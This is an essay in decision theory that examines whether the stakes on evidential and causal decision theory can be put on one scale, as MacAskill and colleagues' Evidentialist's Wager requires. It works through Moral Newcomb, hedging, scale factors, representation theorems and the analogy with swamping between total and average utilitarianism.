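# The intertheoretic comparison objection to the Evidentialist's Wager

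## What is the Evidentialist's Wager, and why does it need a common scale?

The Evidentialist's Wager is an argument about how to act when you are unsure which decision theory is correct. A decision theory is an account of how to choose well when you don't know how things will turn out. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the highest causal expected value, roughly the act likely to bring about the best results. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the highest evidential expected value, roughly the act that would be the best news about how things will go. The two theories usually agree. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that when they disagree, an altruist who is torn between them should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right. The paper circulated in 2019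 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and was published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" favors following EDT because much more is at stake on that theory. The intertheoretic comparison objection is about the phrase "more at stake". Unless the values on the two theories can be put on one scale, the phrase has no meaning, and neither does the advice to follow the theory with more at stake.

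### Moral Newcomb

The paper opens with a case called Moral Newcomb. It is a charitable version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes of money that Robert Nozick published in 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. You have two boxes in front of you. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds either ten doses or none. You may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do. If she foresaw one-boxing, she put ten doses in B, and if she foresaw two-boxing, she left it empty. Counting one life per dose, the payoffs are these:

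| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

Two-boxing saves one more life than one-boxing in each column. The contents of B are already fixed and your choice can't change them, so under CDT you should take both boxes. But people who take only B nearly always find ten doses in it, while people who take both boxes nearly always leave with one. One-boxing is therefore strong evidence that you will save more lives, so under EDT you should take only B.

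In symbols, the evidential and causal expected values of an act A are:

EEV(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) × V_EDT(Oᵢ)

CEV(A) = Σ P(A ⇒ Oᵢ) × V_CDT(Oᵢ)

The Oᵢ are the possible outcomes, and P stands for your credences (your degrees of confidence). P(Oᵢ | A) is the probability of an outcome given that you do A, while P(A ⇒ Oᵢ) is the probability that the outcome would occur if you did A. V is a value function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. The subscripts on V leave open whether the two theories use the same numbers, and much depends on whether they do.

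Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and count value in lives on both theories for now. One-boxing has an evidential expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9, and two-boxing has 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. The causal calculation depends only on your current credence q that box B is full. One-boxing is worth 10q and two-boxing 10q + 1, so two-boxing is better by one life whatever q is. The stakes on a theory are the difference between the expected values it assigns to the options. Here they are 8.8 lives on EDT and 1 life on CDT.

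### From two boxes to a wager

One of the wager's three premises is that you should have at least some credence in EDT, because intelligent and well-informed people accept it. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 31% of the philosophers who answered were one-boxers and 39% were two-boxers. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% were one-boxers and 73% were two-boxers, according to the breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Not every one-boxer accepts EDT, but this matters little to the argument because MacAskill and colleagues extend it to other non-causal theories, such as functional decision theory. The argument also doesn't require much credence, and their own worked example uses only 1%.

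Another premise concerns the size of the world. The universe is probably very big, and it probably contains a great many people who think much as you do and who face similar choices. These are correlated agents, people whose choices yours is evidence about, though you cannot affect them. If you one-box, you gain some evidence that they one-box too, and so that they save more lives. An altruist cares about those lives as well as the ones in front of her. Each correlated agent therefore raises the stakes on EDT. The stakes on CDT stay at one life, because nothing you do with your boxes has any effect on anyone else's. (There may also be agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do. The authors assume that these are the minority.)

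The remaining premise is that you should hedge, which means letting a less credible theory decide when much more is at stake on it. A simple way to make this precise is to maximise meta expected value, an act's value on each theory weighted by your credence in that theory and summed:

MEV(A) = P(EDT) × EEV(A) + P(CDT) × CEV(A)

Someone with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT should two-box if there are no correlated agents, because the credence-weighted gain is 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives from one-boxing and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives from two-boxing. For one-boxing to match two-boxing, the stakes on EDT must grow by a factor of 0.99 / 0.088 = 11.25, from 8.8 lives to 99.

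Now suppose that your one-boxing raises the probability that each correlated agent one-boxes by one percentage point. Each agent then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes on EDT, so 1,025 agents add the missing 90.2 and produce a tie, which one more agent breaks. "The Evidentialist's Wager" compares this number with Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. The paper concedes that the number of correlated agents and the strength of the correlation are a "thorny empirical matter", but 1,025 is very small compared with 10¹⁶.

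### Why hedge?

You might reject hedging outright on the grounds that you ought to do whatever the correct decision theory requires, regardless of your doubts about which theory that is. The paper gives three arguments against this view, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

The first is about dominance. Suppose box A holds $0.98 million for certain and box B holds either $1 million or nothing, with a 99% reliable predictor as before. On EDT the two acts are tied at $0.99 million each, while on CDT two-boxing is better by $0.98 million. It seems clear that you should two-box, even with 90% credence in EDT, since according to EDT you lose nothing by doing so. If box A is instead certainly empty, the two acts are tied on CDT, while on EDT one-boxing is better by $0.98 million. It then seems clear that you should one-box, even with 90% credence in CDT, but neither theory alone yields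 both this verdict and the earlier one.

I find nothing to fault in these verdicts, but they need no common scale.

In each of these cases, only one theory has anything at stake. Zero is the same in any unit, so we can compare the stakes without a common scale. These cases can't support the wager, because both theories have something at stake in it.

In the second argument, something is at stake on both theories. It uses two cases from MacAskill's *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). In High-Stakes Predictor I, an opaque box holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box holds a stick of gum. Only the gum is at stake on CDT, while a million lives are at stake on EDT, and intuitively you should one-box. In High-Stakes Predictor II, the opaque box holds a million doses plus the gum if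 the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and the transparent box holds another million doses. The stakes are now reversed, with the gum at stake on EDT and a million lives on CDT, and intuitively you should two-box. Someone who switches in this way is following neither theory consistently. MacAskill and colleagues interpret this as hedging, and they report a study of their own in which subjects one-boxed more often when the stakes were higher on EDT.

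High-Stakes Predictor II is a fragile example, because EDT favours one-boxing there only if the predictor is almost infallible. At 99% reliability, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of about 990,000 lives and two-boxing about 1,010,000, so the theories agree and there is nothing to hedge. A commenter on MacAskill's 2013 blog post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, which has an early version of the case, similarly suggested that people may two-box because they can't quite believe in a perfect predictor. High-Stakes Predictor I doesn't have this problem. But both cases assume a common scale. Anyone who judges that more is at stake on EDT in High-Stakes Predictor I has already weighed a million lives on one theory against a stick of gum on the other.

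The third argument imagines a book from the year 10,000, when our descendants have discovered the correct decision theory. For $5 you can read what that theory implies for Moral Newcomb, and you will forget the contents right after you choose. Paying and then one-boxing is worse than just one-boxing according to EDT, and paying and then two-boxing is worse than just two-boxing according to CDT. So if only the correct theory matters, you shouldn't buy the book, but not buying it seems reckless when lives are at stake.

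MacAskill and colleagues grant that the dominance and book arguments show only that some sense of "ought" takes your uncertainty into account. They base the case for hedging itself on the High-Stakes Predictor cases and on the thought that anyone who accepts such an "ought" should plausibly accept hedging too. They also leave a regress unsolved. If you should allow for doubt about decision theories, you should presumably allow for doubt about hedging, then for doubt about how to handle that doubt, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that Brian Weatherson thinks this regress is fatal, while Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the rankings of options converge at higher levels. MacAskill and colleagues assume that some solution exists and defend the conditional claim that if you ought to hedge,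 you should generally act on EDT.

### The objection

Even if we accept hedging between theories, each theory's unit of value is a matter of convention. Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks the options, so someone who follows the theory will make the same choices. But meta expected value adds numbers from different theories, and that sum depends on the units.

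Take Moral Newcomb with no correlated agents at all, and divide every value on CDT by 100. The payoffs for one-boxing become 0.1 and 0, and those for two-boxing become 0.11 and 0.01. Two-boxing is still better in both columns, so a causal decision theorist still takes both boxes. The hedged verdict changes completely:

| | In favour of one-boxing | In favour of two-boxing | Hedged verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
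| Original values | 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | Two-box |
| CDT's values divided by 100 | 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | One-box |

One-boxing now wins at 1% credence in EDT, even with no correlated agents, because the unit changed. Dividing CDT's values by any number above 11.25 would have had the same effect. Multiplying them instead would increase the number of correlated agents the wager needs.

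To put the objection generally, write V_CDT = k·V_EDT + m. The constant m makes no difference, because it cancels when you subtract the value of one option from that of another. The scale factor k makes all the difference. If we count both theories' stakes in lives and then convert, hedging favours one-boxing exactly when

P(EDT) × (stakes on EDT) > P(CDT) × k × (stakes on CDT).

Each theory recommends the same choices whatever positive value k takes, so those choices cannot determine k. If nothing else determines it, there is no fact about whether the inequality holds, and the instruction to follow the higher-stakes theory has no content.

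With 1,025 weakly correlated agents, the stakes on EDT are 11.25 times what they were without them. This holds in any unit, because it compares EDT only with itself. The wager needs k for the next step, which is to conclude that the stakes on EDT have grown enough to outweigh those on CDT.

### The same problem in ethics

An intertheoretic comparison is a claim that a difference in value on one theory is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. Philosophers know the difficulty of such comparisons mainly from work on moral uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues introduce it with a moral example. You can save five people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one. Your credence is evenly split between a consequentialist theory, on which you should do it, and a deontological theory, on which you should not. If you hedge, you need to know which theory has more at stake.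 That means knowing whether the net loss of four lives if you hold back, on the consequentialist theory, is bigger or smaller than the wrong of killing someone, on the deontological theory. A consequentialist and a deontologist can each answer, but only from within their own theory, so neither answer tells you how to compare the two.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, likens the missing number to an exchange rate between currencies. Moral theories typically don't specify one, and having some credence in two theories doesn't seem to commit you to any particular rate. He also doubts that a universal scale of moral value would help much. On such a scale, there could be two versions of utilitarianism that rank everything identically, except that one amplifies all the values. The usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version over the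 other, so the way you divide your credence between them would be arbitrary, instead of the exchange rate.

This is why sceptics think the problem blocks hedging. Suppose you find one theory slightly more credible than its rival, and your choice makes a difference of one unit on the first theory and three units on the second. A hedger would follow the second theory because its stakes seem larger. In 2014 Gustafsson and Olle Torpman argued that you should instead follow the theory in which you have most credence. The objection that their policy ignores the higher stakes works only if the two theories' units can be compared. Gustafsson has since given up the policy, but he still finds the comparisons arbitrary.

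Other philosophers are more hopeful about particular cases. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney says sceptics see an "insuperable barrier" to hedging between rivals like Kantianism and utilitarianism, and replies that some classes of theories share enough principles to allow comparison. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the wager needs such a comparison, but they think EDT and CDT are much easier to compare than the two theories in the trolley case, because both can use the same value function.

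## How does the paper put the two theories on one scale?

Robert Nozick combined the two theories' expected values long before the wager. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he multiplied an act's causal expected value by one weight and its evidential expected value by another, and recommended the act with the highest total:

Decision value(A) = w_C × CEV(A) + w_E × EEV(A)

This looks like meta expected value with weights in place of credences. But Nozick's weights measure what he called the "legitimate force" of each principle, not confidence in it, so they can be adjusted to offset any change of scale. If you divide all the values on CDT by 100, you can multiply w_C by 100 and every verdict stays the same. Someone who uses this formula doesn't need a separate comparison between a unit of value on CDT and a unit on EDT, because the weights already include one.

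MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, objects that Nozick can't explain why the weights should have one ratio rather than another. On MacAskill's own view, the weights are your credences, which explains their ratio. But a 99% credence in CDT stays at 99% whatever unit you measure value in, so the scale factor has to come from somewhere else.

In a comment under his 2013 post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill wrote that comparisons of value between EDT and CDT "are easy", so you can just take an expectation over the two theories. He gave no reason there, but in a footnote in chapter 6 of the thesis he notes that EDT and CDT agree about what to do in all the many cases where P(A ⇒ O) = P(O | A). He proposes using this agreement to normalise them, that is, to fix the scale factor between them.

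The footnote's argument is missing a premise. Each theory recommends the same acts whatever the scale factor is, so agreement about what to do can't determine the scale factor unless we also assume that the choice matters equally on both theories.

With that addition, the proposal works better than a similar one in ethics. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested finding options where two moral theories agree on the ratios of value differences, then treating the differences themselves as equal. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show that this leads to contradictions. Take a utilitarian who counts years of life and a prioritarian (someone who gives more weight to the worse off) who counts the square root of each person's years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if you save her. Both theories agree that saving the second girl adds as much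 value as saving the first. Saving either girl adds 9 units of value for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. But if Annie and Betty are 64, the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units.

This can't happen with EDT and CDT if their value functions differ only in unit and zero point. Wherever the two kinds of probability match, a difference in value on CDT is k times the difference on EDT. Since k is the same in every such case, setting k = 1 in one sets it in all of them.

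### One person, one set of values

In "The Evidentialist's Wager", MacAskill and colleagues argue from the formulas instead. The two formulas differ only in the kind of probability they use, P(O | A) or P(A ⇒ O). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory likewise asks how we should interpret the probability of a state "if" one performs an act. Nothing in that dispute is about how good the outcomes are. A decision theory tells you how to act on the values you already have, and it doesn't tell you what to value. So the two theories should use the same value function:

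V_EDT = V_CDT

This makes k equal to 1, so the stakes in Moral Newcomb are in the same unit and we can compare them directly. They are 8.8 lives on EDT and 1 life on CDT.

MacAskill and colleagues point out another advantage of giving the two theories identical value functions. An act's evidential and causal expected values then differ only when the two kinds of probability differ for some outcome, which is where we'd expect the theories to disagree. With k = 1/100, even saving a life with no predictor involved would have different values on the two theories. A sceptic could reply that different numbers needn't mean disagreement, since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. To show that identical value functions are more than a convenient convention, we need to know where the values come from.

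The values of outcomes might come from an axiology, a theory of which states of affairs are better than which. Imagine an altruist who is certain of her axiology and accepts no side constraints, such as a ban on lying. She wants to do whatever leads to the best outcome in expectation and is unsure only how correlation and causation should enter the calculation. Her axiology gives each outcome one value, which she uses in both theories' calculations.

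MacAskill and colleagues extend this to an altruist who is also unsure about axiology. Suppose she has 80% credence that only human lives matter and 20% credence that a chimpanzee's life matters just as much as a human's. She might then count saving a chimpanzee as worth 0.2 human lives under both EDT and CDT. If EDT and CDT used different value functions, at least one would misrepresent how she values outcomes given her uncertainty.

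That seems right, but the figure of 0.2 already assumes that a human life is worth the same on both axiologies, which is itself an intertheoretic comparison. The argument begins only once she has settled on a value function. It shows that doubt about decision theory doesn't make outcomes harder to value, but it doesn't solve the existing problem of comparing value across axiologies.

### Values built from preferences

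Some decision theorists derive values from a person's preferences, using a representation theorem, rather than taking them from outside. Such a theorem shows that if your preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a value function such that you prefer one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value.

Suppose you are indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 10% chance of saving ten. If we assign 0 to saving nobody and 10 to saving ten people, then saving one person must get 1. If we instead assign 1,000 to saving ten, saving one gets 100. Your preferences fix the ratios between differences in value, but we choose the unit and the zero point. In other words, your value function is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

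MacAskill and colleagues use a theorem from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that is general enough for both EDT and CDT. It starts from two conditional rankings, one of what you prefer and one of what you find more likely. For example, you might prefer going for a walk, supposing it is sunny, to reading indoors, supposing it rains. You might also find rain, supposing it is cloudy, more likely than a breeze, supposing it is sunny. If the two rankings meet suitable conditions, they are matched by exactly one probability function and by a value function that is unique up to its unit and zero point.

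The ranking of likelihoods is needed because preferences alone do not settle the ratios of value differences in Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory, the standard version of EDT (Joyce 2000, *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*). An outcome can be halfway in value between two others on one acceptable set of numbers and two-thirds of the way up on another, if the probabilities shift to compensate. Without the ranking, the two theories would have no stable scale to share.

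Joyce treats an act's expected value as its desirability on the supposition that you do it. In simplified form:

U(A) = Σ P(ω supposing A) × V(ω)

Each ω is a complete description of how things might be. You get EDT if you suppose A evidentially, as something you have learnt, and CDT if you suppose it causally, as something you bring about. Both theories use the same V(ω), and Joyce writes that the choice between these perspectives is "the sole source of their disagreement".

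However, one person's actual rankings can't satisfy the conditions for both theories. In Moral Newcomb, an evidential decision theorist ranks one-boxing, supposing she one-boxes, above two-boxing, supposing she two-boxes, while a causal decision theorist ranks them in the opposite order.

MacAskill and colleagues get around this by supposing only a tautology, a statement that is true no matter what, like "it will rain or it won't". Supposing a tautology adds nothing new, so it shouldn't matter whether you suppose it evidentially or causally. The rankings that remain are about what you would be glad to learn. A causal decision theorist can admit that she'd be glad to learn that she will one-box, because that would mean box B is probably full. She only denies that this is a reason to one-box. Rankings on a single supposition are enough to build a value function, so we can build V once, supposing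 only the tautology, and use it in both formulas.

The method has one exception, given in a footnote to the paper. It fails if you are certain that some proposition is false, but think it might have been true had something else been the case. Suppose you are certain that a dam won't burst, because you are certain that you won't open its gates, but you think it would burst if you did. When you suppose nothing, the burst has zero probability, so your rankings in that case may not determine how bad it would be. Yet CDT needs that value to assess opening the gates. This shouldn't be a problem for anyone who is still deliberating and gives every relevant outcome a nonzero probability.

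The choice of theorem matters more. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) recovers the decision maker's causal judgements from their preferences over interventions. If we used one theorem to build values for CDT and an unrelated one for EDT, each set of values would have its own arbitrary unit. Joyce's framework helps because it allows a single construction for both.

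### Does the theorem show that k = 1?

The theorem gives the two theories a shared family of value functions, but strictly speaking, this doesn't put them on one scale. If V represents your preferences, so does V/100, and the theorem doesn't rule out using V for EDT and V/100 for CDT, the same change of unit that gave rise to the objection.

The best reply is that it would be unreasonable to use a different utility function for each theory. There is one person with one set of rankings, and we assign numbers to those rankings once. If we multiply the numbers by 100, we do so for both theories, and the hedged verdict stays the same. Using a different scale for each theory could distort the verdict, but that doesn't show that the theories can't be compared. Utilitarianism and Kantianism are harder to compare, because they rank options differently and have no common set of rankings to put numbers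 on.

I think this reply succeeds for the values of outcomes because of the earlier premise that what you value doesn't depend on which decision theory is true, not because of Joyce's theorem. The theorem shows that someone whose values come from her preferences can accept that premise too.

### Do outcomes have to include distant people?

Outcomes do have to include what happens through other people's correlated choices, and the identity fails badly if we leave that out. Suppose you have a twin who always chooses as you do, and who faces a separate Moral Newcomb problem with her own 99% reliable predictor. Take the outcome "I one-box and save ten people", which leaves the twin out. On EDT, its value has to include what your choice tells you about her. If you one-box, she one-boxes too and can expect to save 9.9 people, for a total of 19.9. For "I two-box and save eleven people", the total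 is 11 + 1.1 = 12.1.

On CDT, your choice makes no difference to the twin, and Box B is full in both of these outcomes, so we add the same number t to each for the people she can be expected to save. The totals are 10 + t and 11 + t. Saving ten is better by 7.8 lives on EDT and worse by one life on CDT. The two theories now rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so no positive scale factor could turn one set of values into the other.

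The remedy is to include the twin's action in the outcome. "I save ten people and she saves ten" is worth 20 lives on both theories, and the correlation affects only how probable it is. MacAskill and colleagues do this when they say that the simple table for Moral Newcomb is incomplete and must also describe the boxes that correlated agents face. Joyce's formula already does this, since his V applies to complete descriptions. As Joyce stresses, we can still use coarser outcomes if we calculate their values from the complete ones. But the theories disagree about the probabilities used in those calculations, so we shouldn't expect the coarse values to be the same on both theories.

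### From outcomes to acts

The harder problem is that V_EDT = V_CDT is about outcomes, while hedging requires comparing how strongly each theory favours an act. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. In his thesis chapter on decision theory, MacAskill uses "value" instead and adds, "I don't think that anything of importance hangs on this."

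This matters because the reason to save one more life by two-boxing if CDT is true may not be exactly as strong as the reason to do something that is better news by one life if EDT is true. We could hold the values of all outcomes fixed and still claim that reasons are a hundred times stronger if CDT is true. For hedging, that would have the same effect as setting k = 100.

Attitudes to risk show how this can happen. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If you maximise expected dollars, you should take the toss, which is better by $1. A cautious person might instead maximise the expected square root of the dollars. For her, the certain $49 is better by 7 − 5 = 2. Both approaches can use the same dollar amounts, but we can't tell from those amounts whether her 2 is more or less than the other's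 $1.

The best reply draws on the footnote in MacAskill's thesis. Suppose that when you can save a life for certain, with no predictor and no correlations, the reason to save it is equally strong on EDT and CDT. We can then compare how strongly the theories favour any two acts by measuring both against that reason. On EDT, the reason to one-box in Moral Newcomb is as strong as the reason to save 8.8 lives for certain, while on CDT the reason to two-box is as strong as the reason to save one.

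The same method fails for the cautious person. For her, going from nothing to $49 is worth 7 and going from $49 to $100 is worth 3, while the differences in dollars are 49 and 51, so the exchange rate depends on which certain gain we start from. The exchange rate between EDT and CDT is the same wherever we start, so the comparison depends only on whether a certain rescue matters equally on both theories.

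### Why should a certain rescue matter equally?

Tarsney would answer that the theories have enough in common to compare. His main example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty matters too. She treats a unit of pleasure as equally valuable either way and uses it to compare the theories. If beauty does matter, a unit of it is worth as much as a unit of pleasure. So if she has 60% credence that only pleasure matters, ten units of beauty count for as much as four units of pleasure.

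EDT and CDT have even more in common than Clara's theories, since they can share an entire axiology as well as the rule of maximising expected value. But Tarsney allows that common ground sometimes isn't enough to put two theories on one scale. Clara might think that if there are objective moral facts, only pleasure is good, but that if value depends on what we care about, beauty is good too. A unit of pleasure might then be worth a different amount on each theory. Similarly, someone might accept CDT only as part of a view on which we are specially responsible for what we cause. She could then reasonably think that a rescue matters more if CDT is true.

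Tarsney also considers theories that have much in common but no precise shared unit. In his example, one theory gives everyone's interests equal weight, and another gives double weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing. If nothing explains the doubling, it may be unclear whether the second theory gives more weight to the badly off or less to everyone else. He suggests that the badly off then count for somewhere between one and two times as much on the second theory as on the first. EDT and CDT might likewise be only roughly comparable, with a range of acceptable values for k.

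MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that Tarsney assumes Clara should, other things being equal, give pleasure the same value on each theory, which is what the sceptic denies. They want an account of what makes such comparisons true, and they propose a universal scale. On the usual view, they say, the only basic facts about choiceworthiness are relations between options. They suggest that choiceworthiness is more like mass, on the view that a stone outweighs a pebble because each has its own mass. If options have their own amounts of choiceworthiness, we can compare the amount an act would have if one theory were true with the amount it would have if another were.

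This account allows pairs of theories like Gustafsson's two versions of utilitarianism. The book calls the one with the larger differences in value an amplified version of the other. Its example is Sophie, who used to give extra weight to her family and now thinks everyone counts equally. She might have concluded that family ties never added any value, so her family matters less than she thought. Or she might have concluded that she should treat everyone as family, so strangers matter more. The two views recommend the same acts, but more is at stake on the second. On the first, killing someone is wrong because it reduces welfare, while on the second it also violates a special relationship.

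Gustafsson finds differences like these arbitrary. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that we can have reasons to believe one version rather than another. If Sophie changed her mind because her family ties seemed a matter of luck, she should favour the version that treats everyone as family. In general, she should revise her beliefs no more than her new arguments require.

The book sets aside uncertainty about theories of rational choice, but the same reasoning gives the best case I can find for k = 1. Suppose someone gives up EDT for CDT after thinking hard about Newcomb's problem. Her reasons have no bearing on how much it matters to pull a drowning child out of a pond when no predictor is involved. If she now thought it mattered a hundred times more, she would need a further argument, and the usual arguments for CDT don't supply one.

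This makes k = 1 the most natural choice without ruling out the others. If amplified versions are possible, then "CDT" names a family of theories, one for each positive value of k. Someone unsure which is true should presumably spread her credence over several, and the k that matters for hedging is then her average. The universal scale also may not help someone who thinks choiceworthiness consists only in relations between options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord concede that theories may be incomparable if that view is true, and that we should perhaps give it some credence.

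## Does the shared scale favour evidential decision theory unfairly?

If k = 1, an altruist who hedges on this scale and believes in a great many correlated agents will side with EDT nearly every time the two theories disagree. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that their scale therefore "stacks the deck" in favour of EDT. The worry comes from ethics, where a natural-looking scale can let one theory decide almost everything.

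### Total and average utilitarianism

Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians want to maximise the average. In a world with only one person, the sum and the average are equal, so we might put the two views on one scale by supposing that differences in welfare matter equally on both in that world. But if each of n people gains one unit of welfare, the total rises by n and the average by only 1. In a world of eight billion people, that improvement would matter eight billion times more on the total view than on the average view.

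In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden applies this to someone who could raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If the average is now x, total happiness rises by 6 billion × x, while the average falls by x/2. The stakes are 12 billion times as large on the total view, so a hedger should go ahead unless she thinks the average view is more than 12 billion times as likely to be right. Hedden thinks this conclusion is crazy. The case is an example of swamping, where one theory decides nearly every case because its stakes are nearly always larger.

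*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes matching the two views at one-person worlds as "partisan towards total utilitarianism". Matching them at worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people would unfairly favour the average view, because it would then have far more at stake in almost every real decision. The paper instead proposes a "principle of equal say", under which theories you find equally credible should have equal influence over what you do.

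Setting k = 1 looks a lot like matching at a one-person world. It makes the stakes on EDT and CDT equal when your choice correlates only with what it causes. Adding correlated agents then raises the stakes on EDT alone, much as adding people raises them on the total view. If swamping is a good reason to reject the one-person scale, it may also be a good reason to reject k = 1.

### Evil Twin

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the analogy is flawed. On the one-person scale, they say, the average view never has more at stake than the total view, whereas on their own scale CDT sometimes has more at stake than EDT, as in a case called Evil Twin.

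Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity. Box B holds $20,000 for the same charity if a 99% reliable predictor foresaw that you would take B alone, and nothing otherwise. Your evil twin faces the same problem with all the amounts halved, and he always chooses as you do. His money goes to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels out one of yours.

On CDT, two-boxing is better by $10,000, with or without the twin. On EDT without the twin, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800 and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $10,200, so one-boxing is better by $9,600. But if you one-box, so does the twin, and his one-boxing does $4,800 more harm than his two-boxing would, so on EDT one-boxing is better by only $4,800. A hedger should now two-box unless her credence in EDT is above about 68%, which is the wager in reverse.

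With m evil twins like this one, the evidential case for one-boxing is worth $9,600 − $4,800m:

| Evil twins | Advantage of one-boxing on EDT | EDT favours | More at stake on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,600 | One-boxing | CDT |
| 1 | $4,800 | One-boxing | CDT |
| 2 | $0 | Neither | CDT |
| 3 | −$4,800 | Two-boxing | CDT |
| 4 | −$9,600 | Two-boxing | CDT |
| 5 | −$14,400 | Two-boxing | EDT |

With three or more twins, both theories favour two-boxing, so there is nothing to hedge. EDT has the larger stakes only with five or more, when the difference in stakes no longer affects the choice.

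The example doesn't need a twin, because CDT already has slightly more at stake without him, $10,000 against $9,600 (first row). With a 99% reliable predictor and no correlated agents, CDT has more at stake whenever box B might hold less than about 2.04 times what box A holds. If B might hold $15,000 instead of $20,000, the stakes on EDT fall to $4,700. (High-Stakes Predictor II was meant to give CDT the larger stakes too, but it needs a nearly infallible predictor.) So k = 1 doesn't guarantee EDT the larger stakes.

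### The average view can have more at stake too

The other half of the reply is wrong. The total and average views disagree only when the number of people can change, and then the average view sometimes has more at stake. It can't have more at stake when the population is fixed at n people, because any change in average welfare then changes the total by n times as much.

If a second person with a welfare of 0 is added to a world with one person whose welfare is 100, the total stays at 100 but the average drops to 50. On the one-person scale, the stakes are zero on the total view and 50 units on the average view. If the second person's welfare is 1 instead, the views conflict. The total rises by 1 and the average falls by 49.5, so someone with equal credence in both views should follow the average view.

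The result depends on how many people already exist. If 98 people have an average welfare of 100, adding someone with a welfare of 1 lowers the average by exactly 1 and raises the total by 1, so the stakes are equal on the average and total views. With more people, the stakes are higher on the total view, and with eight billion they are about 80 million times as high.

This pattern doesn't depend on matching the views at one-person worlds, because changing the scale only moves the point at which one view starts to outweigh the other. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) consider adding one person whose life is worth living but whose welfare is below average. They show that, on any fixed scale and with any nonzero credence in the total view, a hedger should favour adding the person once the existing population is large enough. The average view is more likely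 to prevail when the population is small. Hedden likewise notes that, for a given drop in average happiness, the average view swamps the total view when the population increase is small, and is swamped by it when the increase is large.

So the two scales don't differ in kind, since each allows either theory to have more at stake. Critics of the one-person scale can accept that the average view wins in tiny populations, because their complaint is about real decisions, which take place in a world of billions of people. The reply works only if CDT has more at stake reasonably often in decisions people actually face.

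MacAskill and colleagues don't think the shared scale favours EDT unfairly. They say that cases like Evil Twin are "few and far between". If your choice is correlated with one person's, it is probably correlated with a great many people's, and it would be a striking coincidence if their choices offset yours just enough to leave EDT with little at stake. Even one good twin, who shares your values and faces half your amounts, would raise the stakes on EDT from $9,600 to $14,400. They conclude that whether EDT swamps CDT "will depend on which correlations the agent takes to hold", but that EDT usually swamps CDT given the correlations they think likely.

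### Is the scale responsible?

We can test this by keeping k = 1 and changing only what the altruist believes about the world. In Moral Newcomb, someone with 1% credence in EDT should switch to one-boxing once she believes there are more than 1,025 weakly correlated agents. Her scale stays the same throughout, so EDT must win because of her beliefs about the world.

This isn't enough to answer the objection, though, because the total view also wins on the one-person scale only when enough people exist. A critic could grant that swamping depends on both the scale and the size of the world, but argue that since we know the world is large, we should choose a scale on which no one theory dominates.

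This is a reasonable question in the utilitarian case, because there is no obvious place to match the two views. Hedden points out that matching them in one-person worlds contradicts matching them in two-person worlds, just as Annie and Betty's ages gave conflicting exchange rates between the utilitarian and the prioritarian. We have to pick one kind of world, and neither view gives us a reason to choose one over the other.

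EDT and CDT seem to face the same problem. Suppose a million perfect copies of you are each standing beside a pond in which a child is drowning. If you jump in, so will they. Jumping is the right choice on both theories, but a million lives are at stake on EDT and only one on CDT. We could insist that the rescue matters equally on both theories, which would make k equal to a million. The critic might add that rescues with no correlations are no more realistic than one-person worlds, since in a very large universe nearly everything you do may tell you something about what distant people do.

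Total and average utilitarians disagree about how good outcomes are, so they have no common value function. But at the pond, an evidential and a causal decision theorist can agree that saving a million children is a million times as good as saving one. They disagree only about whether the other 999,999 rescues give you a reason to jump. Setting k to a million would hide this disagreement by making every life count a million times as much on CDT, even in a rescue with no copies.

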